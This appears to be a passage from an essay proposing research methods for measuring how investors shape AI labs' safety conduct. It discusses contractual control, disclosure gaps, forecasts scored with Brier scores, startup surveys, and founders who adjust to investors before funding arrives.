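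Contracts can sometimes rule out formal influence without any data on a lab's conduct. Under the share structure that Anthropic disclosed, ordinary shareholders could not elect any director whom a united group of founders opposed, even if Amazon sold its whole stake to unaffiliated buyers who could vote the shares.

If influence depends on formal rights, Microsoft should have got much more of what it wanted in OpenAI's 2025 restructuring than in the timing of new models, because its veto didn't cover releases. Its gains in the restructuring fit that prediction, but one investor at one lab is weak evidence, and Microsoft may have cared more about its returns than about release timing.

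The biggest risk is treating a limit on investors' formal power as a limit on all their influence. Microsoft had no vote on Sam Altman's return to OpenAI, but its job offers helped bring him back. An investor with a veto can also influence a lab without using it, because managers don't propose what they know the investor will reject.

Many of the documents come out late or not at all. Amazon didn't disclose the size of its stake in Anthropic, so in June 2026 Fortune could report only estimates, which put it in the mid-to-high teens of percent. Private labs such as Mistral don't have to publish their investors' terms, and court exhibits exist only where somebody has sued. Outsiders can therefore read the contracts only of labs that have listed on a stock exchange or been involved in a lawsuit, and those labs may not be typical.

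Labs could fill some of these gaps themselves by publishing a governance map and a decision register, as *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes. Rivals would learn how a lab is governed but little about what its models can do. A register that recorded who asked to change a release date, and whether the date changed, would capture some of the persuasion that doesn't appear in contracts. However, investors would probably start making sensitive requests by phone to keep them out of the register.

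### Forecasts made before a listing

People can explain almost any decision after the event, so it helps to have them commit to a prediction first. It is too late to do this for the listings of Anthropic and xAI's owner, SpaceX, which raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News. Researchers could still do it for OpenAI, which hasn't listed yet.

The questions must be specific enough for a stranger to settle. For example, in the year after it goes public, will OpenAI delay releasing a finished model by at least four weeks and give safety as the reason? Someone who thinks public shareholders discourage such delays might put the chance at 20%, while someone who thinks they make no difference might say 50% if OpenAI had done this in about half of earlier years.

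The Brier score, a common way to mark such forecasts, squares the difference between the forecast and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The first forecaster scores (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64, if OpenAI delays a model and 0.04 if it doesn't. The second scores 0.25 either way. The worse forecaster could easily score better on a single question by luck, so a useful study would need dozens of questions. It should also include the same questions about labs that aren't going public, because a new law or a more dangerous generation of models could change conduct at every lab.

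Neither explanation implies an exact probability, so a supporter who forecasts poorly can make a good explanation look bad. A study could reduce this problem by asking several supporters of each view for forecasts and publishing their reasons along with their numbers. Another problem is that OpenAI will choose when to go public, and it may pick a time when no difficult safety decision is coming up.

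Forecasters could prepare for a change of control at Anthropic in the same way. Mowshowitz expects the Long-Term Benefit Trust to run the company once enough founders have left, and thinks it looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. If the founders left while the shareholders stayed much the same, the usual predictions would reverse. Safety conduct should stay steady if investors shape it, but change if early investors chose the lab for its founders' views, since those founders would be gone. The comparison would be imperfect because ordinary shareholders would gain power when the founders' share lapsed. It might also be many years before anyone could score the forecasts.

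### Adding smaller AI companies

Studying small AI companies would solve the problem of having too few labs to compare, because there are thousands of them. Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022) show what such a study might look like in *Ethical AI Development*. They wrote to 3,790 AI startups in early 2021 and got 225 replies. Of those companies, 58% had a set of ethical AI principles, and more than half of that group had dropped data, lost a sale or dismissed an employee because of them.

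The paper's results on investors depend heavily on how startups are compared. In one version of the analysis, startups with money from institutional investors were 25 percentage points less likely to have principles. Another version allowed the link to differ between startups that had raised money by the end of 2019 and those that hadn't. Among startups that had raised money by then, those with institutional investors were about 30 points more likely to have principles. The abstract mentions only the positive link. A study of investors and safety could easily have the same problem, so researchers should publish their method before they see the data.

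Startups that shared data with a technology company were 23 percentage points more likely to have turned down business because of their principles. The large companies may have influenced the startups by passing on their standards. But Bessen and colleagues concede that startups with principles may have been more likely to find such partners. They surveyed each company only once, so they couldn't tell whether the principles or the partnership came first.

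A larger sample resembles the frontier labs less. The startups in this survey had 36 employees on average, and their ethical problems were mostly about privacy and biased data. Giving up a dataset is very different from delaying a model that might help someone build a weapon. Investors probably also have more power over a 36-person company with few other funding offers than over Anthropic, so a large effect among startups could be close to zero at a frontier lab. Companies that train their own large models, or build AI for biology, would be a reasonable compromise, though there are far fewer of them.

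Researchers would also have to decide which investors count as safety-motivated. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler describes voluntary commitments on responsible AI that startups and venture firms can adopt, including forecasting risks and testing products. A list of the venture firms that signed would be easy to use, but it would include some that signed for the publicity, which would make safety-motivated investors look more like other investors than they are.

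Current research on investors and responsible AI mostly covers their opinions. ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business* describes an 18-month project of interviews, surveys and events involving more than 200 venture and growth funds. According to Project Liberty Institute's *Pioneering VC Survey*, nine in ten investors see a financial opportunity in responsible AI tools. But an investor can want to own a company that sells safety tools without ever asking an AI lab to delay a release. If the same researchers returned in a few years and asked what the funds' companies had done, their survey would provide the early record of investors' views that most studies lack.

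Adekoya's review of four venture firms is the closest existing work on the labs' own backers. Adekoya recommends tracking how such firms respond to AI incidents and new regulation. That would be a better test than counting their deals, because investors don't choose when an incident happens.

### When founders act before the investor arrives

Most of these studies test whether a lab's behavior changes after an investor gains a stake or some power. Founders who guess what the next investor will want make their changes earlier, so in the studies those changes look like something the lab would have done anyway.

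In the worked example, the lab's score was 60 just before its new shareholder arrived. Suppose it had been 64 a year earlier and fell to 60 because the founders heard that their old investor was in trouble and began preparing for a less patient one. The comparison labs stayed at 45 that year. Measured from the earlier date, the effect is (50 − 64) − (41 − 45), or −10. The original estimate of −6 left out the 4-point drop before the shareholder arrived.

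Starting the measurement earlier helps only if researchers know when the founders began to prepare for an investor's exit, and a longer period leaves more time for other things to change. Sudden bankruptcies are less affected by this problem than ageing funds, because founders who take a fund's money can find out that same day when it is due to close.

The other studies would miss changes that labs make in anticipation of investment, though for different reasons. Two labs that courted the same investor may both have changed their plans to please it, so the one that got the money and the one that narrowly missed it will look alike. A founder hoping for money from Jaan Tallinn might talk more about risk before meeting him, and scorers would record this as conviction. A contract doesn't show what a founder assumed before anyone drafted it. OpenAI may already have adjusted its conduct for the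 stock market before its listing, so forecasters who compare its conduct before and after the listing would miss that change.

If every lab expects the same pressure from investors, comparing labs won't reveal its effect, so researchers would need an event that changed what some founders expected without changing who owned their labs. Suppose the US government unexpectedly banned Gulf states' funds from buying shares in AI companies. Labs that had been counting on Gulf money would lose a reason to please those governments, while labs that had never sought it would be unaffected. If the first group then took a harder line on an issue such as chip exports to the Gulf, that would be good evidence that they had been holding back to attract future investors.

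Otherwise the best evidence is what founders write to each other before a funding round. Amodei's memo on Gulf money and Mira Murati's notes on OpenAI's revenue target both show lab leaders considering what investors would want. Outsiders know about these documents only because of a leak and a lawsuit, and founders who learn from those disclosures will put less in writing.
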